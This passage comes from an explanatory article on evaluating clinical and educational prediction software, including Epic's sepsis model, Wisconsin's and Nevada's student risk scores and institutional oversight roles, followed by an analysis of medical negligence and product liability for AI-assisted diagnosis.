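A badly chosen target is even harder to spot, because each prediction can look right. The invented software predicts transfers to intensive care. If doctors rarely transfer very old patients, it will give those patients low scores. They then stay on the ward, so a reviewer who checks the predictions one by one will find that they came true.

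Counting outcomes could make a very effective system look useless. When a flag leads to treatment that works, the patient doesn't deteriorate, and the hospital counts the flag as a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this problem by running the software for some months before staff see any scores. If staff already see them, an analyst can compare outcomes for people just above the threshold for a flag with outcomes for people just below it.

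### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic hospital. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, since an alert is of little use by then.

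The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the threshold the hospital used, which was within the range Epic suggested. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The software flagged about 22 of them, missed 44, and raised about 160 false alarms. Andrew Wong told reporters that the model was "firing significantly often" with minimal benefit over usual practice (MedCity News, 2021).

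Much of the trouble came from how Epic defined the sepsis its model was meant to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to detect sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh doesn't think Epic made an error in its analysis, but he thinks its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. Nurses couldn't have found this problem by checking alerts, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics looks correct.

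Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. This version uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust the model to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In each health system, they looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

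| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and the researchers found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. But a threshold of 37, which suits Emory, would catch far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, so a hospital can't copy this setting from another, even one that uses the same product.

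The last column matters too. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients were so ill on arrival that staff probably needed no alert, but a hospital that reads only the headline figure will overestimate how many cases its software catches.

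Even the better version produces many false alarms. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital group can test a sepsis prediction model before relying on it. Mass General Brigham trained the model's second version on about 250,000 of its own past patient visits, then ran it for more than five months without showing anyone the scores. The researchers computed the AUC every week to check for drift in the model's performance and found none.

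They also measured the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis. Among patients admitted after an operation, like the woman in the invented case, the AUC was 0.91 under a definition based on a federal quality measure, 0.84 under the one common in research, and 0.60 under one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each figure is based on 55 to 210 cases, so all three are rough. But a hospital that chose its definition after seeing the results could make the software look excellent or nearly worthless, so it should choose beforehand and write down why.

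TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that, in a recent review, researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair answer for hospitals that have upgraded, but by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

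### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) labelled each pupil green, yellow or red for low, medium or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels of about 215,000 pupils with what later happened to them. About 97% of pupils labelled green graduated on time, as did 83% of those labelled yellow and just under 70% of those labelled red. The system therefore ranked pupils reasonably well, but most of those it labelled red still graduated on time.

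The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), in which two Black students respond to the system, reports that nearly three-quarters of its predictions were wrong, and that it was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found the scores more accurate for non-White pupils. Both findings can be true if they measure different errors, as the made-up figures below show.

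| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 50 | 300 |
| Flagged, did not graduate | 10 | 105 |
| Flagged, graduated | 40 | 195 |
| All graduates | 960 | 850 |
| Share of flags that were right | 20% | 35% |
| Share of graduates who had been flagged | 4% | 23% |

A flag in group B is more likely to be right, but a pupil in group B who goes on to graduate is more than five times as likely to have been wrongly flagged. A counsellor who is given a list of names marked in red would see neither percentage. When the groups' graduation rates differ, an education authority often can't equalise both kinds of error, so it has to decide which matters most. If students find the label stigmatising, the share of graduates wrongly flagged seems the better one to prioritise.

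Perdomo and colleagues also found a racial gap in the scores, which estimated each pupil's chance of graduating on time on a scale from 0 to 1. Among pupils whose real chance was about 80%, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who needed help just as much.

To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared pupils who scored just either side of the department's cut-off of about 0.755. Those just below it were labelled high-risk, and those just above it were labelled moderate. These pupils are nearly identical on average, so a gap in their later graduation rates is probably an effect of the label. The researchers estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval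 ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12.

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), which drew on the findings before publication, reported that the system had no effect on graduation for these students. The published paper says only that the researchers can't rule out a lack of effect. The difference matters because a gain of 5 points would be large, roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school somewhat below the middle of the ranking and one near the top. After a decade of use, the state couldn't tell whether the system was helping these students a great deal or wasting money.

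The researchers also question whether schools need individual scores. They argue that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would raise graduation rates just as much, since five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. This would be cheaper and wouldn't label any child. They warn that the result reflects how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not hold in a place like New York City. Choosing pupils this way also wouldn't help a struggling pupil in a successful school, and the boy in the invented case might be one. The department removed the scores from school dashboards in October 2023.

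### Nevada's at-risk funding

Nevada uses a similar score to distribute money. A program from the school software company Infinite Campus combines about 70 pieces of information on each pupil into a number between 50 and 150. Education Week (2024) compares it to a credit score and notes that it can change every day. Each October the state counts the pupils whose scores are in the lowest fifth. In the 2025 fiscal year, a district received an extra $3,294 for each of them, unless it already received money for that pupil as an English learner or through special education.

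The state previously counted pupils who qualified for free or cheaper school lunches. The Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Definition History* shows how much the new method changed:

| Fiscal year | At-risk pupils funded | Amount per pupil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, by school lunch | 247,286 | $243 | $60 million |
| 2024, by score | 63,325 | $3,137 | $199 million |

The total more than tripled, so the smaller count was not simply a way to save money. But the cut-off always captures one pupil in five, so the state would count the same share even if every pupil's prospects got worse. According to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now argues that the state decided how many pupils it wanted to serve and used a "secret algorithm" to arrive at that number. A paper for the state's own school-funding commission,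 published by the Nevada Department of Education, says the method "lacks transparency".

Nevada counts every pupil below the cut-off as at risk, so no counsellor can correct an individual case, and checks on the totals are the only safeguard. The state commissioned one such check, *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), which found that the score classed 46% of Black pupils and 9% of White pupils as at risk. A wrong flag could stigmatise a pupil in Wisconsin, but in Nevada it brings money to the pupil's school, so the more worrying error there is to miss a pupil who needs help.

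In the study, 60% of at-risk pupils scored at the lowest of four levels in reading and writing tests, compared with 26% of other pupils. If a fifth of the pupils tested were at risk, then every 1,000 included 120 at-risk pupils at the lowest level and 208 others. Most of the weakest readers were therefore outside the at-risk category. This doesn't prove that the score is wrong, because some of them will graduate anyway and some attract funding under another heading. Tanner and colleagues prefer the score to broad categories such as poverty, but they assume that it predicts graduation accurately. The state should test that assumption by following pupils on both sides of the cut-off until their graduation date.

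They also found that many pupils moved in or out of the category within a year, mostly because their scores changed. Districts receive money based on the previous October's count, so the pupils who qualified may no longer be the ones at risk when a school wants to spend the money on them.

### Who does the checking

These checks need people with time and authority. In guidance from the American Medical Association, Justice (2025), in *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, puts executive accountability first, followed by working groups, a process for assessing vendors, and continuing oversight. Applied to the two invented institutions, the jobs might look like this:

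| Job | Hospital | Education authority |
|---|---|---|
| Own the system | A named senior doctor answers for its results | A named official answers for its results |
| Approve it before use | The safety committee approves the purpose, the threshold and the evidence | A panel approves each use, so moving pupils between tracks needs its own approval |
| Test it locally | Analysts run it silently on the hospital's own patients | Analysts compare old scores with who actually left school |
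| Monitor it | The quality team counts misses and false alarms every month, by ward and patient group | Analysts count flags, actions and outcomes every year, by school and pupil group |
| Report incidents | Nurses report patients who deteriorated, including those without a flag | Counsellors and parents report flags that were wrong or did harm |
| Switch it off | The manager on duty can suspend it at any hour | The official can withdraw the scores from every school |

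The owner shouldn't also do the testing, because she has a reason to want good results. Incident reports can miss cases like that of the woman with sepsis, because staff tend to report what they see on a screen, and in her case nothing appeared. To find such cases, the hospital would have to start from its list of patients who got worse and check which of them the software had flagged.

Being able to switch a system off is of little use if there is no plan for working without it. Wong, Currey and colleagues couldn't test Epic's old and new models silently side by side, which would have been ideal, because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care. A hospital in that position will be slow to suspend a faulty score. It should decide in advance which result will lead it to suspend the score and how nurses will then screen patients. The invented hospital could, for instance, suspend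 its score if the score catches fewer than half of deteriorating patients for two months in a row.

### Duties in health care

California also passed SB 503, which covers the same clinical systems as AB 1979 and takes effect on the same day, 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight, developers and deployers must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", meaning worse access, care or outcomes because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Deployers must also monitor these systems' effects.

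The law would help the woman with sepsis only if the score tends to be too low for people of her age or another protected group she belongs to. Bowel surgery is not a protected characteristic, and a model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group has no biased impact. So a hospital could comply with these duties on bias while using software as weak as Epic's first version. But checking for bias would also show the overall miss rate, because an analyst has to count the misses before she can break them down by age and race.

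SB 503 also requires developers to give deployers documents on intended uses, training data, performance and tests for bias. California hospitals will gain a legal right to these documents four days after the federal disclosure rules for certified record software end.

National guidance goes further than SB 503 but is not yet binding. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued it with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry. Its main recommendations, as summarised by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, are that each hospital should set up a governance committee, test models on its own patients before use, monitor them afterwards for drift and bias, and report safety incidents confidentially to an independent body.

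Palmieri and colleagues object that the guidance leaves many hard questions to hospitals. It advises them to tell patients about AI "when appropriate" and to obtain consent where "relevant", without explaining when that is. Palmieri and colleagues also doubt that many hospitals can afford the monitoring. The Joint Commission has not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. For now, a hospital that ignores the guidance risks little from its accreditor.

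Many hospitals do not make these checks. In a 2025 study by Nong and others, cited by Palmieri and colleagues, 61% of hospitals that used AI or predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. These figures are generous, because a hospital could count a quick look at a hundred patients as a test.

### Duties in schools

Neither SB 503 nor the Joint Commission's guidance applies to schools. The EU's AI Act will require schools to monitor high-risk systems, but only from December 2027. In the United States, civil-rights law provides one reason to test a dropout score. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Markup (2023) that a public body's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropouts is surely such an interest, but without evidence that the system works,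 a state can hardly claim that using race helps prevent them.

This standard puts pressure on a state such as Wisconsin, whose model used race directly. A state could probably avoid much of that pressure by deleting the race field, even if absences, test scores and family income then reproduced many of the same differences between groups. The standard also does not protect a pupil from a score that is equally poor for everyone.

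Schools nonetheless adopted early-warning systems quickly. Perdomo and colleagues cite a federal survey in which 52% of respondents had some kind of early-warning system by the 2014–15 school year. That figure doesn't show whether the systems had been tested. Two earlier randomised trials they describe, one with 73 schools and one with 41, ran for only a year or two and showed little effect beyond a small reduction in chronic absence.

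### Small hospitals and school districts

Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect such hospitals to buy ready-made products and trust the vendor. Money is part of the difficulty, but small hospitals also have too few patients, which more staff would not fix. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year might have 60 patients with sepsis. If its software flags 36 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. If six of the 60 belong to a minority group, the hospital can learn almost nothing about bias from them. It also could not train a model as Mass General Brigham did, because it would need 125 years to collect 250,000 visits.

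Palmieri and colleagues suggest doing much of the work once, for everyone. Hospitals already rely on state licensing instead of examining every new doctor from scratch. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories that would vet algorithms in a similar way. The Biden administration was sympathetic, but the Trump administration opposes the plan, and critics fear that a private body with many industry members could entrench the largest vendors. The Food and Drug Administration could vet algorithms instead, though Palmieri and colleagues think it would need a much larger budget.

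How far a central test can replace a local one depends on the product. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, at four community sites and found that its AUC varied little, from 0.91 to 0.96. This suggests that a small hospital can sometimes rely on results from elsewhere. Epic's second version varied more, and its thresholds differed so much across the four systems that no laboratory could have set them for all four.

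It would be sensible for a central body with enough patients to measure accuracy and bias, and for the hospital to set the threshold. The hospital's share of the work is small. If it has 60 cases a year, a nurse could review the 15 from the last quarter and note which ones the software flagged and when. That won't give a precise rate, but if the software flagged only two of the 15, the hospital should call the vendor that day. A hospital that can't do this check has no way of knowing whether its alerts work, and should not make anyone's care depend on them.

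School districts are in a better position when the state supplies the score. A district with 80 pupils in a year group could not have measured an effect of 5 percentage points, but Wisconsin's education department had scores and graduation records for the whole state. The department could itself have run the comparison around the cut-off as soon as the first pupils with scores were due to graduate. Where districts buy their own software, several could pool their results through the state. Each district would still have to record what its schools did after a pupil was flagged, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the score was useless or the schools ignored a useful one.

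## Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

Even a hospital that tests its software carefully will harm some patients, and some of them will seek compensation. A patient who sues a doctor or hospital normally has to prove that somebody was careless. Claims against the maker of a defective product don't require this proof, but English law probably doesn't treat software on its own as a product. Courts have decided few cases about AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older disputes, and researchers have asked volunteers to act as jurors.

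Two versions of one case show how the rules work. A 50-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. If a clot is blocking an artery in his brain, a drug called t-PA may dissolve it, but if his brain is bleeding, the drug could make the bleeding much worse. A radiologist checks a CT scan first but misses a bleed. A doctor then gives t-PA to the patient, who suffers irreversible brain damage.

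In a "rejected flag" case, the software correctly marks a scan as abnormal, and the radiologist overrides it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment that used this scenario. In a "false all-clear" case, the software misses an abnormality, and the radiologist agrees that the scan is clear.

### What a patient must prove in negligence

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, sets out the English rules. The patient must prove that the clinician breached her duty of care and that the breach caused his injury. He must prove each on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

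English judges decide whether a doctor breached her duty by a test from *Bolam*, a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in *Bolam* was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he lost because doctors at the time disagreed about the right method. In *Bolitho*, a 1997 case about a child who died after a doctor failed to intubate him, the House of Lords added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis, so judges can reject a common practice if its defenders can't justify it.

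To win, the stroke patient needs experts to say that no responsible radiologist would have read the scan as his radiologist did, or gone ahead without a second look. Showing that she was wrong is not enough. If she departed from guidance by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the court will expect an explanation.

Causation can be harder to prove, because the patient was already bleeding when he arrived. If 70 of every 100 patients with a bleed like his recover well without t-PA, he can argue that the error probably caused his brain damage. If only 40 do, he would probably have suffered the damage anyway, and he may get nothing even though the error cost him a real chance of recovery. Berz adds that English judges are reluctant to decide an individual's case from group statistics, so he would also need evidence about his own bleed, such as its size and position.

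Patients who sue in the United States and Germany must prove much the same things, but different people judge the evidence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that American jurors usually choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint an independent expert whose opinion often settles the matter. In England a judge decides without a jury.

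### Rejecting a correct flag

Berz does not think a doctor should be liable merely for declining to follow software that turned out to be right. In her view, a court should expect the doctor to follow the software, or explain why not, only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced its result.

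Suppose the stroke software meets these conditions and highlights the suspicious area on the scan, but the radiologist disagrees with it. If she notes "calcification, unchanged since the 2023 scan", other experts can assess her reason. If she writes only "no bleed", her lawyers will have a harder time defending her. Berz thinks general unease about the software should not be enough to justify rejecting its finding, but evidence of bias, or of a mismatch with the hospital's patients, could be.

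The condition about understanding is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Berz suggests that highlighted images can help a doctor interpret the output, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment such images did little to protect clinicians against a biased model. A court could easily overestimate how much the radiologist learned from the highlighting.

Berz also points out that software that outperforms the average doctor may be no better than the doctor being sued. This argument is most useful to an unusually good radiologist, but she would need figures on her own accuracy to make it.

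Berz argues from existing case law that when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it may infer that the information would have hurt that party's case. If the hospital deleted the highlighted image, for example, the judge could infer that the image would have supported the patient. The same reasoning might help the woman with sepsis if her hospital had deleted the score of 52, but she would first have to show that the hospital should have kept the log.

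### Following a false all-clear

Berz's example of misplaced reliance is similar to the stroke case. A tool for detecting early brain tumours fails to flag one, the clinician orders no further tests, and treatment comes too late. If NICE had recommended the tool, Berz thinks the clinician would start in a good legal position, because relying on it would look like reasonable practice. She would lose that advantage if she ignored a warning in the instructions, used the tool on a kind of patient it was not meant for, or overlooked symptoms that suggested a tumour.

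Liability also depends on what the hospital bought the software to do. Many tools sort scans so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. If the stroke software does only this, an unflagged scan can wait its turn, but the radiologist must still read it as carefully as any other. Berz warns that using a tool to speed up the queue does not excuse a missed finding.

A radiologist might also be negligent for not using AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed group of lawyers, considered this in a legal statement on AI harms published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) describes one of the statement's examples, a radiologist who doesn't use an accurate, cost-effective tool for finding tumours. Clyde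 & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) connects this to *Bolitho*, since a radiologist may struggle to give a logical reason for not using such a tool.

A radiologist can't install hospital software by herself. Berz counts 29 compliance steps that the National Health Service (NHS) lists for adopting AI, 20 of them legally required. A patient whose hospital never bought an AI tool would do better to ask its managers why than to ask the radiologist.

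Patients may have a separate claim if nobody warned them about a known weakness in the software. Under English law, a doctor must disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. Berz thinks these may include the extra risk of misdiagnosis when a hospital knows that its software works less well for the patient's group. The duty may not arise if nobody has tested the software on that group. Under this duty alone, a hospital would be safer from liability if it never tested, so courts need to treat a failure to test as possible negligence too.

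### The hospital

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* reports the taskforce's view that an employer can't be vicariously liable for an AI system's own failures, because AI is not a legal person, but can be liable when an employee acts wrongfully while using it. The patient can therefore claim against the hospital that employs the radiologist if she was negligent.

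An NHS trust also owes its patients a duty that it can't hand over to a contractor. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that the trust cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer. On the usual understanding of such duties, the patient still has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, but the trust can be liable even if that person worked for someone else.

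The hospital can also be negligent in its own right. The taskforce thinks a professional may breach the duty of care by choosing an unsuitable model or failing to test it, and the same reasoning seems to apply to those who buy software for a whole hospital. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, suggests that somebody in the hospital's procurement team owes patients and doctors an obligation to assess a tool and keep monitoring it.

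The woman with sepsis has her best argument here. The board of the invented hospital bought the deterioration score without testing it locally, and managers gave one nurse twelve patients. She would still have to prove causation. If a local test would have shown that scores run low after bowel surgery, she could argue that a competent committee would have lowered the threshold and that her score of 52 would then have brought a doctor. Skipping the test made no difference to her if it would have shown nothing unusual.

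Staffing decisions can be just as important. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys fast, accurate software, has its doctors only check the results, and then gives each doctor more patients because checking takes less time. The doctors soon approve whatever they see. Giorgetti and colleagues worry that such a doctor will be blamed for a workflow the clinic designed. A court that considered only her final approval would overlook the clinic's decision to give her a workload that made careful checking impossible.

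### The developer and the contract

The patient has no contract with the developer, so he would have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care and breached it. The taskforce expects the answer to depend heavily on the facts. Mondaq's *AI Liability* highlights two of the taskforce's more surprising suggestions: that an application developer might take on a duty by supplying software updates, and that a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger".

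Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). That should protect a chatbot company if someone ignores its instructions and uses the chatbot to read a brain scan. It gives much less protection to the developer of stroke software, who knows the harm t-PA can do to a patient with a bleed.

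The contract between the hospital and the developer largely determines which of them bears the cost. It may contain a warranty (a promise about the product) or an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses). It may also limit or exclude liability. DAC Beachcroft notes that a contract can set an accuracy threshold.

Suppose the developer promises that its software will detect 95% of bleeds, but it detects only 80%. The hospital pays the patient £2 million and then claims against the developer. If the contract limits the developer's liability to £200,000, the hospital may have to bear the other £1.8 million, unless the ordinary law on unfair terms helps it. Without the accuracy promise, the hospital might recover nothing.

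These terms don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them. But a clause that requires a clinician to verify every output can still affect the patient's case, because the developer can cite the clause as evidence that it never meant anyone to rely on the software alone. Before agreeing to such a clause, a hospital should work out whether its staff have time to verify every output.

### Liability for defective products

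Product liability is strict, so the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 provides this route in the UK, but its definition of a product starts with "any goods or electricity", and the taskforce concludes that the Act currently covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The patient's rights would therefore probably depend on how the hospital obtained the stroke software, which is hard to justify. He could claim under the Act if the software came built into the CT scanner, but probably not if the hospital rented the same program over the internet.

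Even a better definition wouldn't help the patient much with the rejected flag, because the software worked. He would have to find a defect elsewhere, such as a screen that made the flag easy to overlook. He has a better chance with the false all-clear, but one miss doesn't prove a defect. If the developer accurately reported that its software misses five bleeds in 100, his may be one of those five. If the software actually misses 20, he has a much stronger case, but he would need test results from many other patients to prove that rate.

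The manufacturer also has a "development risks" defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) explains that legislators meant such defences to avoid discouraging innovation. A developer should struggle to use this defence for a weakness that an ordinary test on a few hundred scans would have revealed.

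The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) describes proposals to treat standalone software and AI systems as products, make claims easier to prove, and let claimants sue the software's developer. If there were no British producer or importer, a claimant could sue certain other businesses, such as the manufacturer's authorised representative in the UK. These are only proposals, so the stroke patient can't rely on them yet.

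The new EU Product Liability Directive already takes a similar approach to standalone software. It also covers related services, such as a cloud service that a device depends on. The Law Commission considers covering these services unnecessary because claimants can sue the producer directly. Phillips notes that European legislators have also tried to address the difficulty of proving causation. A directive works through national legislation, so a patient has to rely on her own country's version.

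Both the directive and the British proposals allow claims against anyone who substantially modifies a product. A hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients' data can make the model more accurate, but a court might then hold the hospital responsible for it as if it were the manufacturer.

The directive leaves in place claims that a clinician was careless. These depend mainly on national law, because the European Union withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made them easier. The withdrawn directive's drafters had assumed that cases where a doctor acts on AI advice raise no special difficulty. Berz disagrees, arguing that a doctor can hardly question a recommendation that depends on a hidden bias in the data.

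### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the American public to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read about a case without AI, and others learned what the software had found. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient in this 2025 study:

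| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found the abnormality, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag was judged more harshly than one who had no AI. When the AI also missed the problem, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that people often think of AI as magic and assume it gets everything right, which may be why learning its error rates changed their minds.

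The participants may have given those rates more weight than they deserved. If half of all flags are false, a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again before anyone gives t-PA. The 1% error rate among cleared scans doesn't by itself show that the software is good at finding bleeds. If only one scan in 100 shows a bleed, software that never flags anything would have the same error rate. A lawyer who presents such a figure in court should also have to say how common the condition is.

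In 2026 the same group tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read about the rejected flag. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing what the AI had found, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, she read the scan first without AI, then again with its result, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The true difference plausibly lies between 11 and 33 percentage points.

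Participants credited the radiologist with a more careful process, even though she had missed the bleed twice. That is broadly how negligence should work, since it depends on whether she took reasonable care, not on whether she was right. The result also gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors record a judgement before they see the software's output. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether two readings would help the radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

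A different experiment concerned treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German doctors and laypeople. In their case, a woman with ovarian cancer suffers harm from a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The 1,202 Americans in the analysis rated how reasonable the doctor's choice was, from 1 to 7:

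| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the doctor's choice, whichever dose that was. Even the lowest rating, 4.74, was above the middle of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards thinking a careful doctor could have made that choice. The 248 German doctors were more lenient overall and rated accepting the AI's advice as equally reasonable for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI.

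Their results may even point to the opposite problem. If jurors punish a doctor for rejecting a correct flag, her safest course is to accept every flag. The doctor who reviewed 135 flags would then stop dismissing the 57 she had recognised as false, and her review would achieve very little.

These participants read a short description rather than sitting through a trial, so they heard no cross-examination and did not deliberate with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also told their participants to assume that the treatment had caused the harm, which may be the hardest thing to prove in a real case. We can learn little from the results about settlements, and less about cases in England, where a judge decides. The doctors in Tacconelli and colleagues' study came from four German academic hospitals and may have less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

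### The liability sink

Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects doctors and dentists, has called for law reform because it thinks doctors face legal risk whether they follow or reject an AI system's advice. In the argument Phillips quotes, a doctor who rejects good advice risks a negligence claim if the patient suffers. If she follows bad advice, she risks becoming the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warned of, although she has little control over the system. Medical Protection's paper also criticises the gap in British product law for software.

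Medical Protection represents doctors and can be expected to want developers to pay more, but patients have reason to want this too. A claim against the doctor can leave out those who chose the model, the threshold and the workload, reproducing the moral crumple zone in court. Giorgetti and colleagues add that even where several parties share liability, the human may bear a share out of proportion to their part in the decision.

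The taskforce is more confident in the existing law. It believes judges can adapt negligence to AI as they have to earlier technologies, and can usually apply the ordinary test of whether the harm would have happened without the breach. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the position stayed largely the same after the consultation. The statement doesn't bind any court, but it will probably carry weight. The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is a senior judge, the Master of the Rolls, and judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

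Phillips sees an advantage in this flexibility, because a court could hold both a hospital liable for careless use of a tool and its manufacturer liable for false claims about it. But she points out that without a body of rulings on medical AI, doctors and hospitals can't tell what standard they have to meet. Vos called AI liability "an area where few cases have reached the courts", according to the Law Gazette.

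The taskforce and Medical Protection disagree less than it seems. A judge may well reach a fair result in the stroke case after years of expert evidence, but the radiologist has to decide about the flag immediately. Flexible law also can't compensate a patient when nobody was careless and no product law applies. Brett Dixon of the Law Society of England and Wales welcomes the taskforce's statement in Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*, but says the law is still uncertain on standalone software and harm without negligence. Professional bodies could reduce some of this uncertainty quickly by publishing guidance on when a doctor should override an AI system, because courts consider such guidance when they set the standard of care.

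### California's vetoed limit on blaming the clinician

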